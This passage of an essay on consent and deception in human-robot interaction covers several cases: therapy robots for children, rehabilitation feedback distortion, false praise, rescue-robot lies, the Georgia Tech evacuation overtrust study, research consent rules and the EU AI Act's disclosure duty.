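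It is harder to combine with Level 2. Babel and colleagues suggest that a coach may be effective only if users believe, consciously or not, that it has agency. After a successful dialogue, users would understand that the coach doesn't believe in anyone, which could remove the benefit. If the coach still works, conscious belief wasn't necessary, and the designer should explain why the coach can't use Level 1. A user might agree in advance to be misled, as players do in some games, but would then need to understand what the coach may mislead them about.

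The framework is a preliminary draft, and Babel and colleagues have not tested whether reminders or dialogues work. They acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether a robot that openly denies having agency can be a good tutor or companion. They also anticipate the "Santa Claus AI" problem of when and how to tell a child that the system isn't a person.

### An informed parent and a misled child

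That problem arises in Berzuk and colleagues' example of NAO and the autistic child. The example comes from a 2012 case study by Syamimi Shamsuddin and colleagues, who compared a boy's behaviour with the robot to his behaviour in class. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism when he was with NAO than in class, and he made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher.

One short session with one child cannot show that the robot is an effective therapy. The boy might have responded just as well to anything new and interesting outside the classroom. The researchers also noted a risk that children could become permanently attached to the robot or come to prefer it to people. The benefits may last only if the sessions continue, but continuing them gives an attachment more time to form.

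A parent can understand all of this and, if the family has a real choice, validly agree to the sessions. But the parent's understanding does not correct the child's false beliefs, just as a mother does not learn what a robot cat is when her daughter approves of it. The boy has agreed, at most, to spend time with NAO. He may believe that it likes him and will keep his secrets. The designers encouraged the belief that it likes him by giving it a friendly, humanlike manner. The adults around him are partly responsible for the belief about secrets if they never tell him who can hear the recordings. It may be impossible to know whether the truth would have changed his answer, but the adults can at least explain it to him and watch how he responds.

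Berzuk and colleagues generally regard superficial state deception as less worrying in some respects, but they think it may do more harm here. Over many sessions, the boy could come to believe that he has a relationship with the robot that it cannot actually have. Berzuk and colleagues also suggest that ethical behaviourism could help, because judging NAO only by its behaviour might discourage people from imagining a mind behind it. But Danaher's theory seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it would give the boy good reason to believe that NAO was his friend if the robot were consistently and completely friendly.

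The purpose of the therapy makes consent harder still. The designers cannot confine the illusion to unimportant matters, because NAO's apparent interest in the boy may be what gets him to respond. Successful therapy is also hard to distinguish from undue influence, since in both cases the boy does what the robot encourages. Berzuk and colleagues therefore call for carefully monitoring how far the therapy changes his behaviour. Parents should know which behaviours the therapist wants to change and why. They should also know whether any improvement carries over to people, because more eye contact with NAO is of little use if the boy looks at his classmates less.

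A child's assent requires a simpler explanation than a parent's consent, but the explanation should still be true. An adult could tell the boy that NAO is a machine, that it doesn't miss him between visits, and that grown-ups may hear what he tells it. This need not spoil the sessions. In one experiment, children felt just as close to a robot when they knew a person was operating it, though the experiment did not test autistic children in therapy. The boy should also be able to stop by saying so or turning away. If the robot acts sad when he tries to leave, his staying is much weaker evidence of assent.

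### When parents are also uninformed

Parents can protect a child's interests only if the robot's maker gives them accurate information. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. According to the FTC, Android users had to turn on location sharing to use Apitor's free app and connect their toy. The app included third-party software called JPush, whose developer could collect location data and use it for any purpose, including advertising.

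The Department of Justice filed the complaint against Apitor on 2 September, according to PPC Land's *FTC sues robot toy maker Apitor over children's privacy violations*. It accused the company of collecting children's location data, or causing someone else to collect it, without first notifying parents and getting their consent. Apitor had stated in its privacy policy that it complied with the US children's privacy rule, according to The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data*.

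If the allegations are true, a parent who switched on location sharing may have agreed to let the app connect to the toy, but not to let another company use the child's location for advertising. Apitor would have caused this misunderstanding by leaving out JPush's role and giving a false assurance in its policy. Some parents might have agreed anyway, but the rule requires companies to notify parents and get their consent first.

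The case is a warning for makers of affectionate robots, although the complaint is about location data and these toys are coding kits rather than emotional companions. In the NAO example, an informed parent can compensate for some of what the child doesn't understand. Apitor's alleged conduct would have removed that protection, and the child's enthusiasm could not replace it.

Under the proposed settlement, described in The BayNet's *Apitor Robot Toys Tracking Location Data Without Consent*, Apitor must delete data it collected without parental consent unless it notifies the parents and they approve. It must also obtain verifiable consent before collecting more, limit how long it keeps data, and ensure that its partners follow the rules. The settlement includes a suspended $500,000 penalty. A parent's later approval lets Apitor keep the data, but does not mean the parent consented when Apitor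 collected it.

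## A robot that lies for the user's benefit

Some lies help the person who hears them. A physiotherapist may ask a patient for two more repetitions and then for another five, because the patient needs the exercise and would have stopped if she had known the full number. A rehabilitation robot can mislead her much more precisely, because it measures her movements and controls what she sees of them.

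### Showing patients less than they have done

People recovering from a stroke or brain injury often keep using limited movements even after they become capable of better ones. Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky (2007), in *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*, attribute this to habit, an exaggerated sense of how hard a task is, low confidence and fear of failure. At Carnegie Mellon University, they and their colleagues built robotic equipment for the hand that gets around these obstacles by falsifying what patients see.

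Suppose a patient presses with one finger, and a bar on a screen reaches its target when she applies 2 newtons of force. The machine then gradually changes the scale until reaching the target takes 2.6 newtons. *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, explains that people tend to repeat their previous performance. When the display falls short of it, they try harder until the display recovers. The patient therefore presses 30% harder while believing that nothing has changed.

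In *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion*, Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005) measured the smallest change in force that people could reliably detect. It was about 20% for people aged 18 to 35, 31% for people aged 61 to 80, and 46% for one patient with a traumatic brain injury. Gradual distortion can go well beyond these limits. In the group's experiments, young people ended up pressing 30.0% harder and older people 72.5% harder without noticing. In *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired*, Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004) reported that one person with a motor impairment pressed 97.7% harder.

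The evidence that this improves therapy is much weaker. In *Initial Therapeutic Results of Visual Feedback Manipulation in Robotic Rehabilitation*, Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006) worked with three patients for six weeks each. The assessment at the start of each session underestimated what the patients could do. All three regained some function, but all received manipulated feedback, so nobody knows whether honest coaching would have helped them as much. In the 2007 experiment, 51 healthy adults practised a pinching movement. Enlarging their errors on the screen by 20% affected how much each finger improved but did not speed up learning overall.

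A patient who uses such a machine has agreed to exercise and knows that it takes effort, but the designers have deliberately misled her about how much force she is using. This is external state deception, because her false belief concerns her own body and not the robot's abilities. Whether the truth would have changed her answer depends on what she is asked. She might have refused to press so hard if the screen had been accurate, which is why the designers distorted it. But she might happily have agreed to a programme that hid the real figures.

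Another 2005 result is more troubling for consent. The force shown on the screen accounted for 99% of the variation in how much effort people thought they were making, even when the screen was wrong. Patients normally stop exercising when it becomes too much. If a patient's sense of effort comes largely from the screen, she may continue past the point where she would have chosen to stop. She still has the right to withdraw, but the machine has taken away some of the information she would use to decide when to do so.

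### Praise for wrong answers

A robot can also exaggerate how well someone is doing. Shim and Arkin's *Other-oriented Robot Deception* describes a 2016 experiment with 34 people aged 58 to 95. The participants sorted pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease. At ten random moments, they also heard a list of letters. When the list stopped without warning, they had to name the third letter from the end.

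A NAO robot responded to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture. In a separate round, a screen turned green or red instead. Half the participants always received honest feedback. For the other half, the robot or screen treated wrong answers as right once the person had made more than two mistakes. The robot gave each person in this group about two false signals on average.

The deceived participants answered 5.3 of the ten questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rated their workload lower on all six measures. Three of these differences were significant: frustration (p = 0.044), time pressure (p = 0.009) and effort (p = 0.006). Since the researchers made six comparisons, a stricter threshold of about 0.008 would be reasonable, and only the difference in effort would meet it.

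Shim and Arkin take the ratings to mean that false praise made people more engaged. The lower effort ratings could equally mean that people who thought they were doing well tried less hard. The robot may have made the task more pleasant, but there is no evidence that it improved anyone's performance.

The false praise was for the memory questions, not the pill sorting. This matters because someone who joins a training programme usually wants to learn whether she can do the task. If a robot praised her for putting pills in the wrong compartments, she might go home believing she could manage her own medicines. The distorted force display at least serves what the patient came for, since pressing harder may strengthen her hand. False praise for pill sorting would work against the trainee's purpose, and it is hard to believe she would have agreed to it.

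The researchers also told participants that they would earn $5, $10 or $15 depending on their performance, but paid everyone $15 regardless. Few people would have refused to take part if they had known this, so the lie probably did not conceal a deal-breaker.

### Playing down an emergency

Human rescuers sometimes understate a victim's injuries, because fear can make it harder for the victim to cooperate. In *The Benefits of Robot Deception in Search and Rescue*, Shim and Arkin argue that rescue robots should be able to do the same and propose a method for deciding when to deceive.

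The robot stores past cases, each with a situation, an action and a score for how much the action benefited the victim. When it meets a new victim, it finds the cases most like the present one and excludes those without a positive score. It then picks one of the rest at random, with higher-scoring cases more likely to be picked, and adapts the action to the new situation. If no case qualifies, it behaves truthfully. The stored cases do not separately record whether the victim would have accepted a lie.

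Suppose such a robot finds a woman under a collapsed wall and tells her that her broken leg is only bruised. If the lie keeps her calm until a doctor arrives, she has made no decision based on it. But if the robot offers to drag her out at once, and she accepts because she thinks moving a bruised leg is safe, she has agreed to a risk that the robot hid from her. Rescuers can often justify treating an unconscious person without consent, but that justification doesn't apply to this woman because she is awake and able to answer.

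*RoboLeaks*, a paper by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues presented at a human-robot interaction conference in 2025, also mentions rescue as a setting where playing down the danger can be useful. The researchers propose a much milder experiment, in which a robot with an expressive face would praise students for wrong guesses in the code-breaking game Mastermind while showing signs of nervousness that hint at the lie. It would widen its eyes, blink 50% more often, raise the pitch of its voice and hesitate. The researchers expect these cues to make the robot seem more humanlike and more transparent, but they have not yet tested this.

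Nervous blinking is a poor substitute for telling someone the truth. The paper acknowledges that individual cues are generally unreliable signs of lying in humans. It also suggests that the cues could work as "subconscious signals", but a signal that a person doesn't consciously notice cannot satisfy the understanding requirement. Since the robot isn't actually nervous, it would be using one deception to reveal another. A robot that looked frightened would also be unlikely to calm people in an emergency.

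### When people accept deception in teaching

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues asked Americans when a teacher may deceive a learner. They ran three online surveys in early 2023 and kept the answers of 86, 82 and 78 people. One survey was about human deceivers and the other two about robots, with or without videos.

In two risky scenarios, the teacher gives a 70-year-old false encouragement about sorting pills, or falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into a pool. In two safer ones, the teacher lets an older adult or a child win at the board game Connect 4 by playing badly or ignoring cheating. The table shows the percentage of answers, not of people, that accepted deception, because respondents answered several questions about each scenario.

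| Scenario | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, survey with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video of this scenario) |
| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most answers opposed deception about pills and swimming, whoever the deceiver was. Opinion on the board game was almost evenly split when the deceiver was a robot, except in the text-only version with an older adult. In that survey, the most common reason for rejecting all deception about the pills was that mistakes could seriously harm or kill someone. Some people who rejected deception in the board game thought letting an older adult win was patronising.

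The surveys suggest that people care about the risk, but Cruz and colleagues caution that the scenarios differ in other ways. A child who jumps finds out about the lie immediately, for instance, while an older adult may never learn that her pills were in the wrong places. Respondents were also judging what a teacher should do to somebody else. A person may reject false encouragement for a stranger but want it for herself, or the reverse.

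### What experiments have measured

*Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a 2025 systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, covers 16 studies in which a robot deliberately deceived participants, with 2,663 participants in total. The main outcomes were trust, how people experienced the interaction (including engagement), whether they noticed the deception, and how they behaved or performed. Some studies also measured attachment, workload or blame.

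None of the 16 studies measured whether anyone's consent was valid. The closest measure, used in three studies including Shim and Arkin's, was whether people found the deception acceptable. As in the survey about secret recording, these ratings don't show whether anyone had consented. Researchers could have asked participants what they thought they were agreeing to and whether they would have refused if they had known about the deception.

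Loss of trust is a practical reason for designers to be cautious. In one driving simulation, people trusted a robot less after learning that it had lied to them about the police, whichever apology it gave. A patient who discovers that her therapy robot has been understating her strength may likewise stop believing it when it is accurate.

The evidence that deception improves performance is mixed. The review concludes that exaggerated praise or altered feedback led people to try harder or persist longer, but Shim and Arkin's experiment doesn't support this. An exercise study by Katie Winkle and colleagues better supports the use of a different kind of deception to improve performance. People did more voluntary repetitions with a robot that claimed to be pleased to work with them, or to share their exercise preferences, than with one that didn't try to be sociable.

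### Judging a lie by its purpose

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue that social robots need to be able to deceive, because people rely on small deceptions to get along. They think we should judge a statement by the goal behind it, not only by its truth. By this standard, a display that understates how much force a patient is using is much better if the goal is to restore the use of her hand than if the goal is to sell her more sessions.

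In *Robot lies in health care* (2015), Andreas Matthias defends some deception of patients and sets out when it is permissible, based on how it affects their autonomy and trust. There are good reasons to treat health care separately, because clinicians already have a duty to act in the patient's interests and can check whether a treatment is working.

Autonomy can count in favour of a lie as well as against it. A woman who regains the use of her hand can dress and cook for herself, which gives her more control over her life. But consent also protects her control over the therapy. She may want to save her strength for an evening with her grandchildren, or prefer a slower recovery to exhausting sessions. A therapist who hides how hard the woman is working makes that choice for her, even with excellent motives.

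A lie also has to provide the benefit claimed for it, and do so better than an honest method would. The therapist could first try telling the patient that her assessments underestimate her strength, and raise the target openly. If the patient then works just as hard, the lie is unnecessary.

It may also be unclear who benefits. One experiment in the review used a robot referee in a reaction game. When several players responded within half a second or a second of one another, the robot said the winner was whichever of them had lost most often. Esposito and colleagues classify this as deception for the benefit of others, though it benefited the losing players more than whoever had actually won.

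### Whether the person would have agreed

Another defence is that the person would have consented even if she had known the truth. On Dougherty's account, this defence can be sufficient, because if the truth would not have changed her decision, the lie concealed no deal-breaker. But it is difficult to know what she would have decided.

Surveys are of little help in predicting whether an individual patient would agree to be deceived. Shim and Arkin asked participants whether a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this helps humans. The average answer was 3.24 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statement that a robot should always be honest scored exactly 3. Participants were slightly more willing to accept deception when the question named a setting such as medicine or education. A therapist who concluded from these results that her patient would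 agree would do little better than chance.

In the referee experiment, the 24 students were no less willing to play again after learning that the robot had lied. This suggests that many of them would have agreed to the lie, but a false result in a game does very little harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about what people would accept in months of tiring therapy.

Guessing what someone would have wanted makes most sense when nobody can ask them. Hand therapy is usually planned in advance with a patient who is awake, so the therapist can ask. A therapist who avoids the question because the answer might be no cannot safely rely on the consent the patient gives. The staff who played down the on-screen pet's constant watching had the same problem.

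### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Asking a patient for consent need not ruin the trick, because she can know that the screen may mislead her without knowing when. Participants in a blinded drug trial similarly know that they may receive a placebo and agree not to be told whether they have.

An agreement for the hand therapy might say:

"In some sessions, the screen will show less force than you are using, so that you work harder than you think. We won't tell you which sessions. The machine will never let you use more than the limit your doctor has set. Your therapist will always see the real figures and will show them to you every Friday. You can stop, or switch to an accurate screen, at any time without giving a reason."

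This tells the patient what the deception is about, why the therapist wants to use it and how far it can go. It leaves out only the timing and the exact amount of distortion, the details that would most easily let her correct for it. It also confines the deception to one measurement, so the agreement would not cover lies about an injury, the cost of treatment or who receives the robot's recordings.

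There is some evidence that distorted feedback can affect people even when they know about the distortion. Kim and Mugisha (2014), in *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait*, had nine healthy people walk on a treadmill while two bars showed the lengths of their left and right steps. The researchers exaggerated the right bar by up to 16%, fully explained this to the walkers, and asked them to keep walking naturally. The walkers still adjusted their gait, and at the greatest distortion their left steps were about 4% longer than their right ones. Afterwards, they said they had been unaware of any change.

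The effect was smaller than in an earlier experiment where people had not known about the distortion, so telling people made it less effective. The walkers were also young and healthy, and were changing the balance between their steps rather than working harder. But the researchers had told them which bar was wrong and in which direction, which is more than the patient in the hand therapy would need to know. A therapist could also mix accurate and distorted sessions to make it harder for the patient to learn to discount the screen.

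The experiment also shows why permission needs limits. The walkers knew about the distortion and tried to resist it, but they could not fully do so. A patient who has agreed to be misled may likewise be unable to protect herself once the session begins. The machine should therefore enforce the force limit itself, and the therapist should watch for pain and fatigue instead of waiting for the patient to complain.

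The agreement should also say when the deception ends. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) points out that the customer in the ice cream routine always gets the cone in the end. In therapy, the weekly figures end the deception by correcting the patient's false belief, which lets her decide whether to continue. Researchers who deceive participants have a similar obligation, and *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) advises them to warn participants in advance or at least explain the deception thoroughly afterwards. Some patients with brain injuries will need more frequent reminders because they may forget that they agreed.

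If the patient asks during a session whether the screen is accurate, the robot can avoid both lying and spoiling the exercise by saying, "You agreed that I wouldn't tell you until Friday. Would you like to change that?" If she says yes, it should show her the real figures.

False praise is harder to arrange in this way. A person who knows that the robot will sometimes celebrate her mistakes has less reason to feel proud when it celebrates. She could still agree to a robot that cheers after every answer and gives her the true score at the end. Its gestures would then encourage her without indicating whether she was right, and she might still enjoy them.

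Advance agreement hardly helps the woman under the collapsed wall, who has probably never discussed rescue robots with anyone. The robot can still comfort her without lying. It can tell her a doctor is coming, if that is true, and it doesn't have to describe her injury unless she asks or must make a decision that depends on it. If she asks how bad her leg is before letting the robot move her, it should tell her what it knows.

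## A staged fire with an unreliable guide robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would still follow a guide robot out of a building in a fire emergency after watching it get lost. According to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a slide presentation by Wagner, one of the researchers, the team recruited 26 people at Georgia Tech for the main experiment and paid them $10 each. They asked each person to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article, but did not mention an emergency.

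Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a brightly coloured machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It seemed to drive itself, but a hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 people straight to the conference room, but with the other 13 it entered the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

After the participant closed the door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in by a different door, marked with exit signs. All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost.

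The researchers then tested 16 more people to find out what would make them stop following it.

| How the robot behaved | People | What they did when the alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|
| It went straight to the room | 13 | All followed it |
| It got lost on the way | 13 | All followed it |
| It stopped on the way, and an experimenter said it had broken down | 5 | All followed it |
| It broke down and gave directions from where it had stopped | 5 | 4 followed its directions and 1 used the marked exit |
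| It broke down, then pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture | 6 | 2 followed its directions, 2 waited beside it and 2 used the marked exit |

Across all five versions, 37 people followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 left by the marked exit, according to figures Robinette gave R&D World.

Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. Few had noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency.

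### Doubts about the fire and about the robot

Participants could be wrong about how well the robot knew the building and about whether there was a fire. The researchers gave the robot a label, lights and arms to encourage trust. These features suggested an ability to guide people that the robot may not have had, which is superficial state deception in Danaher's terms. The researchers also used smoke and an alarm to create the false belief that there was a fire, and the robot reinforced it by directing people to an exit, which is external state deception.

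It is hard to know how firmly people held either belief. Wagner's slides report low scores for realism, though participants became noticeably more confused. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

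Following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds, because there was a real exit at the back and the smoke was in the hallway people had come in by. Still, people tend to leave a building by the door they entered, so those who followed the robot went against a strong habit. The dark room is much better evidence of over-trust (more trust than a robot's abilities justify), but only six people faced it.

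### Whether the result holds up

In a later study with 112 people, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning. A robot offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. This confirms that people readily follow a guide robot, but does not show that they do so after seeing it fail.

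Simulations have given quite different results. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner describes an online experiment in which a virtual robot guided people to a meeting room before an emergency. The researchers varied whether the robot made mistakes on the way and whether a crowd later ran in the opposite direction. They also compared a robot that led people all the way out with a series of robots that each pointed them to the next.

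| Type of guidance | Earlier mistake? | Followed, no crowd | Followed, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads the way | No | 75% | 45% |
| One robot leads the way | Yes | 60% | Under 12% |
| Several robots point the way | No | 27% | 2% |
| Several robots point the way | Yes | 19% | 3% |

Mistakes and other people's behaviour mattered here. Perhaps people at a computer have time to think, while people surrounded by smoke and noise accept the nearest help. People in a laboratory may also feel more obliged to cooperate with the researchers, in which case the physical experiments exaggerate their trust in the robot.

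The Harvard dormitory study avoids that last problem, because the passers-by did not know they were in an experiment. Booth and colleagues found that 10 of 14 groups let the plain robot in, a much larger share than among people on their own, so being in company evidently did not make people more careful. The study suggests that people's misplaced trust in robots is not just politeness towards researchers, although letting a robot through a door is very different from following one through smoke.

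### When overestimating a robot makes people less careful

Berzuk and colleagues read Danaher as claiming that superficial state deception leads, at most, to overcautious decisions. This is plausible for a robot with painted eyes, since someone who wrongly thinks it can see them may undress in another room, which does them little harm. But during a fire, a person may walk past a marked exit because they wrongly think a robot knows the way out.

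People who overestimate a robot's ability to watch them become more careful around it, while people who overestimate its ability to help them take risks they would otherwise refuse. Berzuk and colleagues raise over-trust as an objection to the claim, and the people who followed the robot's directions to the dark room are a good example of over-trust.

Danaher could reply that he asks people to judge a robot by consistent behaviour, and this robot behaved inconsistently. Its wandering was better evidence of its abilities than the label on its side. That is a fair defence of his theory, but consent depends on what people actually infer, even when they should have inferred something else.

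Robots can also regain people's trust without becoming more reliable. In online simulations described in Wagner's slides, a guide robot took a roundabout route and then tried to make up for it with statements such as "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." Apologies and promises could persuade people to follow it again, and they worked better just before people chose an exit than straight after the mistake. If a real robot said it had fixed its camera when it hadn't, anyone who followed it for that reason would be accepting a risk because of a lie about its abilities.

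Over-trust can also affect proxy consent. The slides include results from a survey about robotic exoskeletons, which support or move the wearer's limbs. The respondents were parents of children with mobility disorders, and the children's average age was nine. 55% of the parents expected their child to climb, jump or run in an exoskeleton. A parent who agrees to one with that expectation has misunderstood a serious risk if the device cannot do these things safely, even if the manufacturer never claimed that it could.

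### Research without full consent

The Georgia Tech participants agreed to follow a robot, answer questions and read an article, but nobody asked them to agree to a fake fire. On Tilton and Ichikawa's approach, the participants' consent could be valid for the part of the study before the emergency without covering the smoke and the alarm. On Bromwich and Millum's account, it matters whether the researchers had reason to think the truth would put somebody off taking part. Many students might have been happy to take part anyway, but someone who had escaped a real fire could easily have refused. The public may be more lenient, since Sommers's respondents tended to think a person had consented even when a researcher had lied about a study's purpose.

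US research rules allow some studies to go ahead without full consent. Under the federal regulation 45 CFR 46.116, researchers must normally give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. But an institutional review board, the committee that checks whether research is ethical, may waive consent entirely or let researchers omit or alter some of the information. It must find that:

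1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or alteration;
3. if they use identifiable private information or biological samples, they could not practicably use unidentifiable ones;
4. the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare; and
5. participants will receive additional relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

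The version in force in 2016 did not include the third condition. A review board approved the Georgia Tech experiment, according to Wagner's slides.

A staged fire easily meets the second condition, because people who expect a fake fire will not react as they would to a real one. It is harder to judge whether the risk is minimal. The regulation defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations. Most people have experienced a false alarm, but false alarms seldom involve a smoke-filled hallway, and Wagner acknowledges that people could be at risk if they panicked.

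The fourth condition is puzzling because deception seems to take away participants' right to make an informed decision about taking part. If boards counted this right, they could hardly ever approve deception, so they presumably have other rights in mind, such as the right to leave.

When a board grants a waiver, it considers the research acceptable even though consent remains incomplete, much as Jubb thinks a tenant may sometimes lie to a landlord. The board therefore has to protect participants, who cannot protect themselves by refusing. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also bars psychologists from deceiving people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

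### Explaining the deception afterwards

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants what was false and why they hid the truth. After a staged fire, they should explain that there was no danger, that a person controlled the robot, and that its mistakes were deliberate. Otherwise, a participant may leave knowing that the fire was fake but still believing that guide robots can be trusted in a real one.

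Wagner warns that news of a fake emergency may spread quickly around a university, so researchers should finish such an experiment within a few days if possible. Under the psychologists' code, researchers should preferably explain the deception at the end of each person's participation, but they may wait until they have collected all the data. Waiting would be a poor choice after a fire alarm, because participants could spend days thinking they had narrowly escaped a fire. Researchers can instead explain at once and ask participants to keep the deception secret.

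A debriefing comes too late for participants to refuse the experience, but they can still decide whether researchers may use the record of what they did. The code requires psychologists who deceive people to let them withdraw their data, though the federal regulation does not expressly give participants this right. A participant who hears the truth and agrees to let the researchers keep her data has validly consented to that use of it, but not to the staged fire. Those who feel most foolish about following the robot may be the most likely to withdraw, which could bias the results, but researchers should accept that risk.

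Virtual reality is another way to reduce the deception. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a participant wears a headset and follows a robot through virtual university buildings. The robot makes obvious mistakes, and then either a fire breaks out or a gunman enters. The participant hears screams and sees people running or collapsing while the robot leads the way past clearly marked exits.

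Making the emergency virtual should keep participants from thinking their lives are in danger, because they know they are wearing a headset. However, the calm opening is designed to make them expect no emergency, and some might refuse to take part if they knew one was coming. For example, a person who has survived a school shooting might refuse to experience a simulated one, even if she were certain it was fake.

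### Asking permission to deceive

In *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004), the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller defend a procedure called authorised deception. Before a study begins, researchers tell people that the description they will receive is inaccurate or incomplete in some respect, that a review board has approved this, and that they will learn the truth at the end. The researchers don't reveal what the deception is, but anyone unwilling to be deceived can decline to take part.

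This is a strong argument, because it is difficult to justify hiding deception from people who would object to it. Researchers lose little by asking if almost everyone would agree, and if many would refuse, they have good reason to doubt that the people they deceive would have consented.

The available evidence is fairly reassuring for researchers who worry that a warning will make participants suspicious and spoil the results. Martin and Katz (2010) found that authorised deception did not affect the size of the placebo effect in a study of pain relief. Wiener and Erker (1986) found that warning students they might be misinformed did not significantly change their judgements about who was responsible for an event.

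A staged fire is a harder test because someone who has just read that the researchers are hiding something may guess what it is as soon as the alarm sounds. Wagner already finds it difficult to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. Researchers could reduce suspicion by asking people to agree weeks earlier to a series of studies, only some of which involve deception. They could then compare how people with and without the warning respond to the same alarm.

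People who give general permission to be deceived also can't anticipate what they would most object to. Someone may agree to be lied to about a survey's purpose without imagining smoke in the hallway. Researchers could add to the standard warning that the study may include a brief, frightening event, and ask everyone about asthma, panic attacks and past trauma. This would reveal more about the study, but it would protect the people with the strongest reasons to refuse.

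US regulations already use a form of authorised deception. Some brief and harmless behavioural studies are exempt from the usual consent requirements, but when researchers deceive adults about a study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if the participants have agreed in advance to be misled. A study that stages a convincing fire would be hard to classify as brief and harmless.

### When people know they can stop

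Authorised deception gives participants better information, but information does not help people who feel unable to act on it. In an experiment that Berzuk and colleagues describe, for example, almost half the participants continued menial tasks at a robot's urging although they knew they could stop. Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues (2016) reported the experiment in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*. Participants obeyed despite repeated protests, and many thought the robot was broken or mistaken.

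In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, a 2013 experiment by the same research group, participants renamed computer files. A robot got 46% of them to keep going until the end, while a human experimenter got 86% to do so. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a robot can exert considerable pressure even with less authority than a person.

These participants could tell that the work was boring and knew they were free to leave, so they did not need more information to decide whether to stop. If they stayed because they felt unable to refuse, the problem was with the voluntariness of their consent.

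The participants who thought it pointless to argue with such an inflexible robot complicate this, because their belief about its abilities may have been false. But they could have walked out without winning an argument, however little the robot understood.

Some people who obeyed may still have done so voluntarily, because they decided that finishing was easier than causing a fuss or wanted to help the researchers. People often give in to mild pressure and still make their own choice. The repeated protests are the best evidence that some people obeyed involuntarily. They also show that a well-designed robot should accept the first clear request to stop, or call a person who can, which would help much more than reading out the consent form again.

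The choice is harder in a real fire, because an insistent guide robot could save someone who would otherwise stay at their desk. Wagner argues that evacuation robots should act with authority and may demand that people leave, but that threatening people is probably unethical. He also thinks that routinely lying or exaggerating to make people comply is probably wrong, though a robot might sometimes withhold distressing news, such as a relative's death, until the person is safe.

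His argument depends on the robot having a safe route out. The lights and forceful gestures that persuade people to follow a reliable robot may work just as well for one that is lost. Wagner therefore says that developers should deploy such robots only after showing that they will do no harm. Robinette adds that robots need a way to signal when people should not trust them. In the Georgia Tech building, the robot would have done this by switching off its lights, lowering its arms and directing people to the exit signs.

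## European rules on telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply interactive robots in the European Union have generally had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. This duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which also bans some harmful manipulation and deception. Both rules affect what people know when they agree to something, but neither sets out what makes that agreement valid.

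The Act defines informed consent for people who help test an AI system in real-world conditions. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must agree voluntarily after learning about every aspect of the test that is relevant to their decision. That comes close to requiring the tester to disclose everything that would make them refuse. People who meet a finished robot in a shop or hotel are entitled to much less information.

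### The duty to say that a system is AI

Article 50(1) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, applies to the provider. This is usually the company that develops the robot and sells it under its own name, not the hotel or care home that uses it. The provider must design the robot so that people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

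The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems that may have to comply. The rule covers only systems that respond to people directly, so an industrial robot in a closed factory is exempt.

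A robot can inform people with a spoken statement or a prominent label. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One clear notice will usually do, but the guidelines call for reminders when users are children or elderly, or may become emotionally attached. The provider must also design the system to reveal that it is AI when someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about this.

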